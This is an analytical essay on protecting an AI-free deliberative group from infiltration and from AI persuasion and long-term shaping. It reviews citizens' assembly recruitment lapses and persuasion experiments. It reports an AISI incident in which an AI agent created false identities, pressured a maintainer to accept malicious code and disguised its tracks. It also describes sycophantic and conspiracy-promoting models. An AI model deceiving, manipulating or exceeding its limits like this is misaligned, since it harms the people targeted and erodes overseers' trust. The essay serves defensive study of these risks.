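An interested party can put its people in the candidate pool and hope that the organisers pick them. If the organisers draw 12 members by lot from 1,000 candidates, the party needs about 56 loyal candidates for an even chance of placing at least one, and any of the 56 might reveal the plan. A group chosen on merit is a much easier target, because one or two people with excellent records may be enough. Montes had such a record, and her supervisors gave her the hardest jobs because she was good at them.

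If the organisers accept applications, the party's people can volunteer. The Irish Citizens' Assembly, which met from 2016 to 2018 to advise parliament on questions such as abortion and climate change, refused direct applications for a similar reason. A polling company, RED C, was supposed to find the 99 citizen members by visiting randomly chosen homes. Each recruit also had to confirm that they were not campaigning for any group with an interest in the Assembly's topics.

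The Assembly refused volunteers, but its random selection still picked a former campaigner. Within about a week of the first meeting, the Wexford Echo (2016) reported that the Assembly had replaced a man after his links to a pro-choice group emerged. He was no longer active in the group but had campaigned four years earlier. Nothing suggests that anyone sent him. The Assembly allowed members to have opinions but excluded campaigners and lobbyists, and an AI-free group would have to draw a similar line.

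The third way is to corrupt whoever does the choosing. Something close to this happened at the Irish Assembly in January 2018. Thirteen new members had joined to replace people who had left, and the Citizens' Assembly (2018) later announced that seven of them should not have been there. One RED C recruiter had found all seven through friends and family and contacted them by phone, instead of knocking on strangers' doors. According to RED C's audit, quoted by Newstalk, the recruiter had asked relatives and friends whether they knew anyone who fitted the criteria.

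RED C's call centre was meant to contact recruits afterwards and confirm that the recruiter had found them properly, but the seven still attended a full weekend and voted. The Assembly's secretariat, which did not work for RED C, discovered the problem through a random check of how members had been recruited. RED C then audited its work and suspended the recruiter (RTÉ, 2018), and the Assembly removed the seven.

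The votes were harder to correct. The Assembly announced that it could no longer determine the majority view on four questions about how Ireland runs referendums. On one of them, 52 per cent had supported changing the voting system for referendums with more than two options. If all 99 members had voted, that would be about 51 votes. Removing the seven members' votes would leave between 44 and 51 votes in favour out of 92, or 48 to 55 per cent, so there may or may not have been a majority for the change.

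There is no sign that the recruiter served an interested party, or that the seven had any shared aim. The recruiter seems to have taken a shortcut over Christmas. But a corrupt recruiter could have used the same opportunity, with far less effort than it takes to fill a pool with loyal candidates, since one person supplied more than half of the replacements. The opportunity also arose often, as the Assembly replaced 53 members over its life, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members*. A sealed group that loses a member to illness faces the same problem, and will probably have to find a replacement quickly.

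The seven had played no part in the Assembly's earlier work, and its chair, the retired judge Mary Laffoy, was satisfied that the incident did not affect it. A shouting match over the recruitment still broke out in the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, according to TheJournal.ie's *Dáil descends into row over Citizens' Assembly recruitment criticism*. An interested party that expects to lose could therefore also use an improper member to discredit the group's conclusion, by placing someone in the group and later exposing them.

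The way the secretariat found the problem is more encouraging for organisers. The secretariat only had to find out whether a recruiter had knocked on a door, which is far easier to establish than what a person secretly intends. The check also came from outside the firm that did the recruiting.

The people who screen candidates may themselves be disloyal. During the search for Montes, the head of the FBI's Cuba unit described the secret investigation to a long-standing colleague, Robert Hanssen, who had begun spying for Moscow more than twenty years earlier (Stars and Stripes, 2022). An organiser who thinks only about candidates can easily miss a spy who is already on the staff and helping to decide whom to trust. A single disloyal official can do less damage if one office draws the names, another checks the draw and neither can replace a member alone.

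### Whether an AI system could recruit

A misaligned AI system, like a person or an organisation, might try to place someone in the group, but it is unclear whether it could turn a candidate into a loyal agent.

The best recent evidence concerns an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, pressing a person to do something. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models on a hacking exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

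In the most serious case, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but it researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another identity.

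AISI gives several reasons for caution. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had to exceed its limits to finish the task, although other agents exceeded theirs even when they had what they needed. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The account is from AISI itself, which planned an independent review by METR and declined interview requests from Scientific American.

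Even taken at face value, the incident falls far short of recruitment. The agent sought a single approval from a stranger and failed to get it. If the maintainer had given in, he would have been tricked, because he would have thought he was dealing with ordinary contributors. A recruited member has to know about the arrangement and keep to it for months after contact ends. An agent that hired someone for a task would come a little closer, but a person paid for a job has not promised anything beyond it. AISI's report contains no evidence of lasting secret loyalty to an AI system, and the agent's repeated attempts depended on the open communication that sealing would cut off.

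An AI system may not need to be a good recruiter if people volunteer. Most of the recent spies in Herbig volunteered, and Montes said yes at once because she thought a weaker country needed her help against a stronger one. Someone could come to see an AI system as similarly in need of help, perhaps after growing attached to it, and decide to protect its interests in the group. If that person never told anyone, including the AI system, there would be no contact or payment to discover. This is speculation, and nobody seems to have estimated how many such people there are.

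A more immediate danger is that the organisers themselves might give an AI system the recruiter's job. Reading 1,000 applications is tedious, and an AI system could produce a shortlist in minutes. If it were misaligned, it could favour candidates who already trusted AI systems or who were poor at arguing against them. It would not have to win anyone's loyalty, and everyone on the list could answer an interviewer's questions honestly and still pass. The Irish method uses census lists, random starting addresses and a knock on every so many doors. It is slow, but people can carry it out and check it without AI.

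## Members persuaded in conversation with AI

An interested party does not need to recruit a candidate whom an AI system has already persuaded. The number of such people in a candidate pool depends on how much conversations with AI systems change beliefs, and on how much of that change remains when the organisers seal the group, which may be weeks or years later. Researchers have often measured the immediate effect, but rarely how much of it lasts.

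### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest tests so far, three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities asked participants to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat by text with one of 19 AI models that had been told to argue for a particular side, and then rate the statement again. On average, people ended up 9.4 points closer to that side than a control group who had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved people 41 to 52 per cent further than a 200-word message from the same model did.

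Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with ten times as much computing power in training adding about 1.6 points. Changes developers made to a model after its main training could matter more, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and sent that reply. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a far larger commercial one. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than half a point.

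Instructing the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, shifting people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Instructing it to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. Conversations with more checkable claims shifted views further, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim.

Across all the experiments, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but in the most persuasive combinations of model and instruction, just over 70 per cent were. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive.

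### Persuasion towards false conclusions

One set of experiments comes close to the rough test for contamination, because it compares persuasion towards false conclusions with persuasion towards true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI model then argued for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

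A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects was small enough to be due to chance. The standard version, with its safeguards, had similar effects. The experiment had no control group, but earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change among people who talked to an AI about something else.

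When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11 points but raised it by only 4.6, partly because it did not argue for the theory at all in 15 per cent of conversations. OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction to promote conspiracies and lowered belief by 14 points instead. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI followed the instruction and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

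Whether a conversation with AI compromises a member depends heavily on the model and on who instructed it. Accurate statements protect members only partly, because GPT-4o could still mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context. Belief in the conspiracy rose even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

### AI against expert human persuaders

Nobody proposes excluding people from an AI-free group because another person has persuaded them of something, so persuasion by AI deserves separate treatment only if it is stronger or more widespread than persuasion by people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the strength of AI persuasion in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, without telling them whether they were chatting with a person or a machine.

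The human persuaders included randomly chosen members of the public, the top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. They also included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The table gives each group's effect on opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political subject.

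| Persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching and spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but that could have been chance. The AI's lead over them fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points, only when the researchers held it to human speed and length. These limits cut its average reply from 294 words to about 50 and raised its response time from under a second to about 92 seconds. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

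The AI's advantage therefore seems to lie in how much it can say. Participants were poor at noticing when it was wrong. The number of inaccurate claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the persuader had made things up.

This is mildly good news for a sealed group. A persuaded member brings in the conclusion and whatever arguments they remember, but not the AI, which could answer every objection with several more facts. The other eleven members would be arguing with someone who can respond only as fast as a person can.

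### How much is left when the group is sealed

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, measured beliefs only right after the conversation, as many experiments do. Two other studies followed up after two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), moral judgements were still different among the 47 people who returned. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people and found no decline in their intellectual humility over that time. But two weeks is short compared with the gap between a candidate's AI use and the group's first meeting.

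The effect of persuasion on political opinions fades considerably over months. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month after people talked to GPT-4o. To follow up their comparison of AI with human persuaders, they got new ratings from 2,782 people in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, so it deserves slightly less weight than their main results.

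Changes in conspiracy beliefs lasted much better. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for about eight minutes. In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more than in a control group that discussed a neutral topic with the AI. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no significant fading. Even if the 14 per cent who dropped out had returned to their old beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

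However, Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* that most of the participants still believed the theory afterwards.

Nobody has tested why one kind of belief fades and the other doesn't. People may work out their opinion on taxation afresh each time someone asks, using whatever they have heard lately, whereas a person who has learned why a particular piece of evidence is wrong may remember the reason. The AI in the conspiracy experiment also addressed each person's own reasons. And because it was moving people towards the truth, much of what they read later would have agreed with it.

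If that last explanation is right, false beliefs might fade sooner, but the experiments can't show whether they do. In the 2026 study, Costello and colleagues corrected the people they had misled as soon as they had measured the effect, and belief fell to slightly below its starting level. Organisers would most like to know how long the false beliefs would have lasted without the correction, but nobody knows.

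### A 10-point shift over ten months

Suppose a conversation moves a candidate 10 points towards handing network defence to an AI system. The table follows the shift under three assumptions.

| Time since conversation | Loses 60 per cent every month | Fades to a lasting 1.5 points | Lasts like the conspiracy results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 month | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 months | 1.6 | 2.2 | 10 |
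| 10 months | 0.001 | 1.5 | unknown |

The first assumption takes the one-month result, about 40 per cent remaining, and applies it again every month. It leaves practically nothing by the tenth month, but the September follow-up found about 15 per cent of the effect. The second assumption fits both results by treating 1.5 points as permanent and letting the other 8.5 fade quickly. After *m* months, the remaining shift is

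1.5 + 8.5 × 0.29^*m*

This combines studies that used different models and topics, so it is only an illustration. It suggests that most of the loss comes early and that a small remainder may last a long time.

A candidate who started at 45 out of 100 would favour the plan on the day of the conversation, at 55, and oppose it again a month later, at 49. One who started at 49 would still be barely in favour after ten months, at 50.5. If single conversations were the only danger, organisers could remove most of it by keeping candidates away from AI for several months before deliberation starts.

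An average of 1.5 points could mean that everyone kept 1.5 points or, worse, that one person in ten kept 15 points and the rest kept nothing. In the second case, a pool of 1,000 candidates who had all had such a conversation would include 100 people with a large and lasting shift. Immediate effects do vary that much. In the first of the 2026 conspiracy experiments, 7 per cent of the people whom the AI argued towards a theory moved by at least 40 points. The published follow-up averages do not show whether the people who moved furthest also kept the most.

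### Why one conversation says little about a hundred

Most candidates will have talked to AI systems many times. Suppose that each conversation on a subject adds 10 points and that 60 per cent of the accumulated shift fades every month. With one conversation a month, the total straight after each one approaches

10 + 4 + 1.6 + … ≈ 16.7 points

With one conversation a week and the same rate of fading, the total shift approaches about 52 points, enough to turn a firm opponent into a supporter. But later conversations may add much less than the first, because the person has already heard the best arguments. If each later conversation adds only 1 point, the total settles at about 5 points. Later conversations might also add more than the first if the person has come to trust the AI.

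An experiment with a single conversation measures only the first 10 points, so it can't show which of these outcomes would follow. Older psychology research doesn't settle this either. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, but most of the increase comes with the second exposure, and heavy repetition can make them suspicious. In the contest with human persuaders, many people took part several times, but within each study they discussed a different issue each time. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

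A few researchers have begun to follow people for longer. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italians, who discussed the same topic with the same model every time. The data should show how opinions develop from week to week, but everyone talked to an AI, so there is no comparison group without AI. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only these 770 stayed to the end and passed the quality checks, and they may have liked talking to chatbots more than most people do. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a chatbot helped people tell true information from false over four weeks. Its influence on them may have grown over that time, while their unaided judgement after using it got worse.

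Four weeks is still short compared with years of daily use. A decisive experiment would randomly assign some people to use a persuasive AI system for five years and others to go without, and it is hard to see how anyone could run it.

### The dispute over extreme persuasive power

Cody Rushing, who wrote *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, would expect such experiments to miss most of the danger, because they leave out the trust an AI system earns by giving useful advice. He lists several other influences on what people believe, including what those around them think, what authorities say, how often they hear a claim, and what would benefit them. A powerful AI system could use nearly all of these, and he thinks an active effort to check claims would be the hardest for it to overcome.

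He thinks such a system could get most people to do something slightly outside the range of normal opinion, such as dropping a trusted adviser, but he doubts that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. He is describing AI systems much more capable than present ones.

The experiments test very little of this list. They mostly vary the arguments and evidence. Participants have no history with the AI, and their colleagues haven't been listening to it too. In the contest with human persuaders, people did not know that they were talking to an AI, so any trust they had in AI systems could hardly have made it more persuasive. In both conspiracy studies, where people did know, participants who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more. However, the 2026 study found that frequent users of AI changed less than others. This is some evidence against a simple account in which using AI leads people to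 trust it and trust leads them to believe it, although frequent users may differ from others in many ways.

Sceptics reply that the measured effects are modest, mostly temporary and produced in artificial settings. The researchers who ran the experiments make several of these points themselves. They paid people to take part, and few people outside a study would spend fifteen minutes in dense political argument with a machine. People may also change their opinions without changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), changes in opinion and changes in action were unrelated. Telling the AI to supply information about an issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get people to sign a petition.

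Talking to an AI can also change what people do, at least briefly. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 14.7 pence more than those who had talked to a professional canvasser. (An earlier version of the preprint gave the difference as 10.8 pence, which Clark reported in *Import AI 462*.) About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

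The sceptics have the better evidence on single conversations, so organisers need not worry much about a candidate who argued with a chatbot about defence policy once last winter. Their other objections matter less for an AI-free group than for an election. A member's whole job is to give opinions, so one who has changed their mind needs no further push to act on it. Nobody has to lure likely candidates into long conversations either, because an engineer or a civil servant may already spend hours a week asking AI systems about technical problems. Those conversations may change their opinions even if nobody has told the AI to persuade them, as spoken conversations with AI models did in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026).

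Rushing's argument is still a forecast, because no experiment has measured what happens when an AI system that has been right for years gives a false answer to an important question. The sceptics' findings are only weak evidence against his argument, because they come from conversations too short for that kind of trust to develop.

### Which beliefs are most at risk

AI conversations have less effect on beliefs that matter a great deal to a person. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world moved by about 6 points, well below the average. The large shifts towards false theories in the 2026 study came from people the researchers had chosen for being unsure.

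Knowing the subject also seems to help people resist persuasion by AI. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This evidence is indirect because the lead doesn't measure the AI's full effect. The difference is also small enough that ordinary expertise would be weak protection.

The case that AI can change technical beliefs relies more on inference, because the experiments used political issues and conspiracy theories. If people rarely notice false claims about British policy, which they can compare with the news and their own lives, they will probably do no better with claims about how a network detects intruders. The AI can also make many such claims, and the number of claims is the best predictor of persuasion.

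Many of the questions an AI-free group might face are of this kind. Few candidates grew up with a view on whether an AI system should defend a government's networks. Those who have one probably formed it recently, on a subject they can't check for themselves, and may well have asked an AI system to explain the subject. Such a view should also be easier to correct than a lifelong conviction. But the corrections in the 2026 study came from a second conversation, in which an AI rebutted the false claims made in the first, and a sealed group would have to find the false claims without that help.

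## Members shaped by years of AI use

Years of AI use may change a member's habits, such as which sources they turn to and which arguments sound reasonable to them. Such a member may have no particular conclusion to report, whereas someone an AI system argued into a conclusion can say what it is.

Candidates shaped by years of AI use may be common. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of repeated chatbot use, cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults said they used AI every day. The experiments on how AI use shapes people last minutes or weeks rather than years, and each tests only one part of ordinary use: writing with an AI assistant, seeing its answers next to one's own, reading what it selects, or relying on it because it is usually right.

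### Writing with an assistant that leans one way

Hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft and polish text, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of how this affects the writer's own opinions, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue each sentence, much as email programs do. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media for one group and criticise it for another.

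People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Some of this came from people accepting suggestions to save themselves typing, and those who rushed were more affected. But participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and the effect also appeared among people who spent four to six minutes on the post. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone.

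Few people noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent thought the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when the suggestions matched their own views, compared with 30 per cent when the suggestions went against them. Even in the latter case, more than half called the assistant balanced and reasonable.

The posts leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence. If the assistant had won people over with good arguments, their posts should have moved towards its view as they read more suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour, so that someone who has just written three sentences praising social media concludes that they like it. The researchers could not establish that this was the cause.

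Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell and her colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Autocomplete suggestions that favoured the tests moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing without suggestions, and their opinions moved less, so new information can't be the whole explanation. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent of users who accepted none of the suggestions, so a candidate who says "I always write my own words" may still have been influenced.

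In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while people without one did not change their views. Warning some users about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others immediately afterwards. About three quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

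Warnings seem to work better when an AI argues openly than when it helps someone write. Both *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a warning made people harder to persuade in conversation. Perhaps a warning is harder to apply when writing with an assistant because people would have to doubt their own sentences rather than a chatbot's statements.

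The failure of the debriefing suggests that telling new members of an AI-free group about a bias won't remove it. But the experiments measured only the effect of writing one essay with an assistant that the researchers had deliberately made one-sided, and they measured it soon afterward. A commercial assistant may be less biased, or biased in different directions on different subjects. Nobody knows whether the effect lasts for months or grows as people write more essays. Mor Naaman, who worked on both sets of experiments, writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help, so that he at least knows the original idea was his.

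### Learning an AI's bias

People can also pick up a bias on questions where they have no opinion. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained an image-recognition system on these answers, it classified sets as more sad 65 per cent of the time. A system trained on such inconsistent answers can improve its predictions by favouring the more common one.

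New participants then judged 300 sets each. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change theirs. The first answer matters most because they gave it before seeing the AI's, so they couldn't have copied it. The researchers also varied whether the answers on screen really came from the AI and what participants believed about them. The table shows how often participants' first answers were "more sad". An unbiased person would give that answer 50 per cent of the time.

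| Source of the answers | Source participants believed | First block of trials | Last block of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |

People who saw human answers and knew they were human averaged 51.5 per cent, with no significant rise. The AI therefore influenced people partly because its answers were more consistently biased, and partly because people took an AI's answers more seriously. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, people switched to it about a third of the time, compared with 11 per cent when the differing answer came from another person.

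In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots was travelling to the right. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 points on average. People who worked only with that algorithm came to overestimate by about 5 points themselves, and their error grew the longer they worked with it. Working with an accurate algorithm made people's estimates more accurate. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

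Candidates who have learned from AI for years may therefore have better or worse judgement than they started with, and they can't tell which by introspection. Glickman and Sharot point out that it can be rational to learn from a system that seems better than you are. The biased algorithm still counts as contamination under the rough test, because it pushed people's estimates to the right regardless of how the dots were moving.

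A bias learned from an AI can also persist after the AI is removed. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people practised a simulated medical diagnosis with a biased system and kept making its errors when they had to work without it. Sealing would likewise remove members' access to AI. Their bias might eventually fade, since Glickman and Sharot's participants began with a slight bias of their own and lost most of it as they practised alone, though they had not spent years acquiring it.

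### Letting AI choose what to read

A person who asks an AI system to summarise a debate also relies on it to pick out the parts that matter. The nearest experimental evidence comes from search engines. In one experiment in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, researchers gave two groups of people search results that favoured one answer to the question of whether people are born gay or choose to be. Before searching, 135 people in these groups preferred the answer their own group's results would favour. Afterwards 159 did, an increase of 17.8 per cent.

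An AI summary could influence people more than search results do, because it may give no sign of what it left out, while someone using a search engine can scroll down or try different words. However, people might also trust a summary less than a page they found themselves. An engineer whose assistant chose all forty papers she has read on network defence could understand every one of them and still have a lopsided view, because the assistant never suggested work by their critics.

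A company could change which issues its assistants emphasize without meaning to change anyone's opinions. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes a hypothetical company that makes its assistants more soothing and hopeful in political conversations. If earlier training had flagged anger about policing as "unsafe" more often than anger about taxes, the new setting might lead the assistants to play down complaints about policing but not complaints about taxes. Users might then come to think of policing as a smaller problem, even if the assistants told them nothing false.

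### Trusting a system that is usually right

Suppose a civil servant checks 1,000 answers from an assistant and finds that 980 are correct. She can reasonably trust it on the next question of the same kind. But if she then asks whether her department should let an AI system run its networks, she can infer very little from the 980 correct answers, because the assistant's maker had no stake in any of those questions. A system biased only on questions where its maker had a stake would have the same record. Trust can still grow with use. In *Tailored to you*, for example, participants found the chatbot more competent and more useful with each session.

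Checking an AI's answers may not keep trust at the right level if people do it by asking the AI. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers went through all 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned GPT-4's conclusion, it tended to defend it, at first with more statistics. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be open about its work, but kept the same conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it used a wider mix of appeals to logic, its own credibility and its rapport with the user.

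A consultant who received an apology, a new calculation and the same answer could reasonably feel that the answer had passed a test, though no outside evidence had been added. People who go through this every week might start to treat a fluent defence as proof. A single task with GPT-4, now an old model, can't show whether anyone formed that habit, but it does show that always questioning what the AI says is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

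AI systems can also win trust by agreeing with people. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) cites a study in *Science* which found that 11 AI models endorsed users' positions nearly 50 per cent more often than human respondents did. People trusted the agreeable answers more and often described the models that gave them as fair or objective. After years of using such models, a member might find ordinary sceptical colleagues in the sealed group unreasonable.

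*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) proposes an explanation for why people do not become more suspicious. People judge a speaker partly by fluency, attentiveness and apparent lack of self-interest. A person usually needs knowledge to speak fluently about a difficult subject, and must make an effort to attend closely to someone else's problem. A language model does both easily, and its false sentences are as polished as its true ones. Nobody is faking these qualities, so people have no deception to detect. Maynard presents this as a hypothesis, and it needs testing.

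### Attachment to a particular system

A user may also become attached to an AI system and care what happens to it. Some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o campaigned to keep it when the company moved to withdraw it, so people will evidently defend a system in public without having a stake in the company that makes it. Some may have wanted to keep a familiar tool, as they might an old word processor, which wouldn't mean that their judgement was distorted. Others may have felt that they were losing a friend. The campaign alone doesn't show how many people had each reason.

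Attachment can begin quickly. Participants in *Tailored to you* felt closer to the chatbot with each session and told it more about themselves, though the study can't show whether closeness led to disclosure or the reverse. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, the *Science* study of agreeable models also found that these models made people more dependent.

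The most extreme cases appear in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which analysed 185 reports of harm. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, at 20 per cent. The researchers identified delusions in 102 reports, and in 59 the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. The median length of use was 12 months among the 64 reports that gave one. People chose to send in these reports, so the sample can't show how common such cases are or whether chatbots caused them. In two fifths of the reports, though, the person had lost insight into their condition and would have been a poor judge of how the chatbot had affected them.

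A much milder attachment could matter in a sealed group. Suppose the question is whether the government should shut down a system that one member has talked to every evening for three years. Nobody has recruited her, and the system has never asked for her help. But she may demand stronger evidence for shutting it down than for keeping it, or hear criticism of it as an insult to a friend. She may also argue that shutting it down would wrong the system. That moral argument deserves a hearing, and it would be more convincing if she also applied it to a rival company's system she had never used.

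### What studies over several weeks have found

A person's beliefs, their certainty and their sense of how much an AI has influenced them can change separately. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) analysed the four weekly conversations in the Talk2AI data, which were about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, participants rated the strength of their original arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views.

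People's certainty was stable, and those who began highly convinced rarely became much less so. How influenced they felt varied more, and many rated the change in their views between 60 and 90 out of 100. Those who trusted AI more reported more change. The study had no independent measure of belief, such as a repeated question about climate policy, so it can't show whether anyone's position changed. Carrillo and colleagues treat the reported change as a feeling of having been influenced, which people can have while keeping their original view.

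In the writing experiments, by contrast, people's opinions changed, but most denied that the assistant had influenced them. If candidates are asked how much AI has changed their minds, some might therefore report an influence that hadn't changed their convictions, while others might sincerely deny one that had.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) lists gradual changes of perspective and loss of skill among the risks of long use, but listing them doesn't show how often they occur. Requarth wrote in May 2026 that nobody had yet followed scientists who use AI in their own field to look for changes in their thinking that the scientists themselves had missed. Any claim about what five years of use does to a person is therefore an extrapolation. It could understate the effect, but it could also overstate it, since people change assistants, argue with friends and find out that they were wrong.

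### Why shaping is hard to see

Suppose a candidate's view on giving an AI system control of network defence depends on two considerations. The AI would respond to attacks faster than people could, which she scores at +6, and the government might be unable to take back control, which she scores at −6. If she gives them equal weight, she is undecided:

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0

She then spends several years with an assistant that talks a great deal about speed and seldom mentions control. Her scores stay the same, but she now gives speed a weight of 0.7 and control a weight of 0.3:

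0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−6) = 2.4

She now supports the plan, though she has not accepted any false claims. If an interviewer asked her whether the AI would be faster, or whether the government might lose control of it, she would give the same answers she would have given years ago. If nobody had asked her about the plan before, there would be no earlier opinion to compare with her present one. There is also no agreed correct way to weigh speed against the risk of losing control, and people often change how they weigh the two for good reasons, such as having lived through an attack.

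Requarth describes something similar in a colleague, a neuroscientist who uses AI feedback on her grant proposals and feels safe because her mind stays active. She can probably tell when a suggestion gets the science wrong, but noticing that her sense of the problem has changed takes a different skill. Even if she rejected every suggestion, she could come away thinking about different questions.

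Expertise doesn't seem to supply that skill. Requarth cites an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The prices swayed both groups' valuations equally. The students admitted this, but most of the agents insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. An experienced candidate may likewise explain a judgement convincingly and be wrong about where it came from.

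### Whether heavy users know AI's faults best

People who use AI every day have seen it invent references, contradict itself and agree with whatever they said last, so they may know better than a newcomer when to be suspicious. That would fit the 2026 conspiracy experiments, in which frequent users changed their beliefs less. Maynard accepts that people learn much of their suspicion from experience, as they did with advertising, and might in time learn to read AI systems better.

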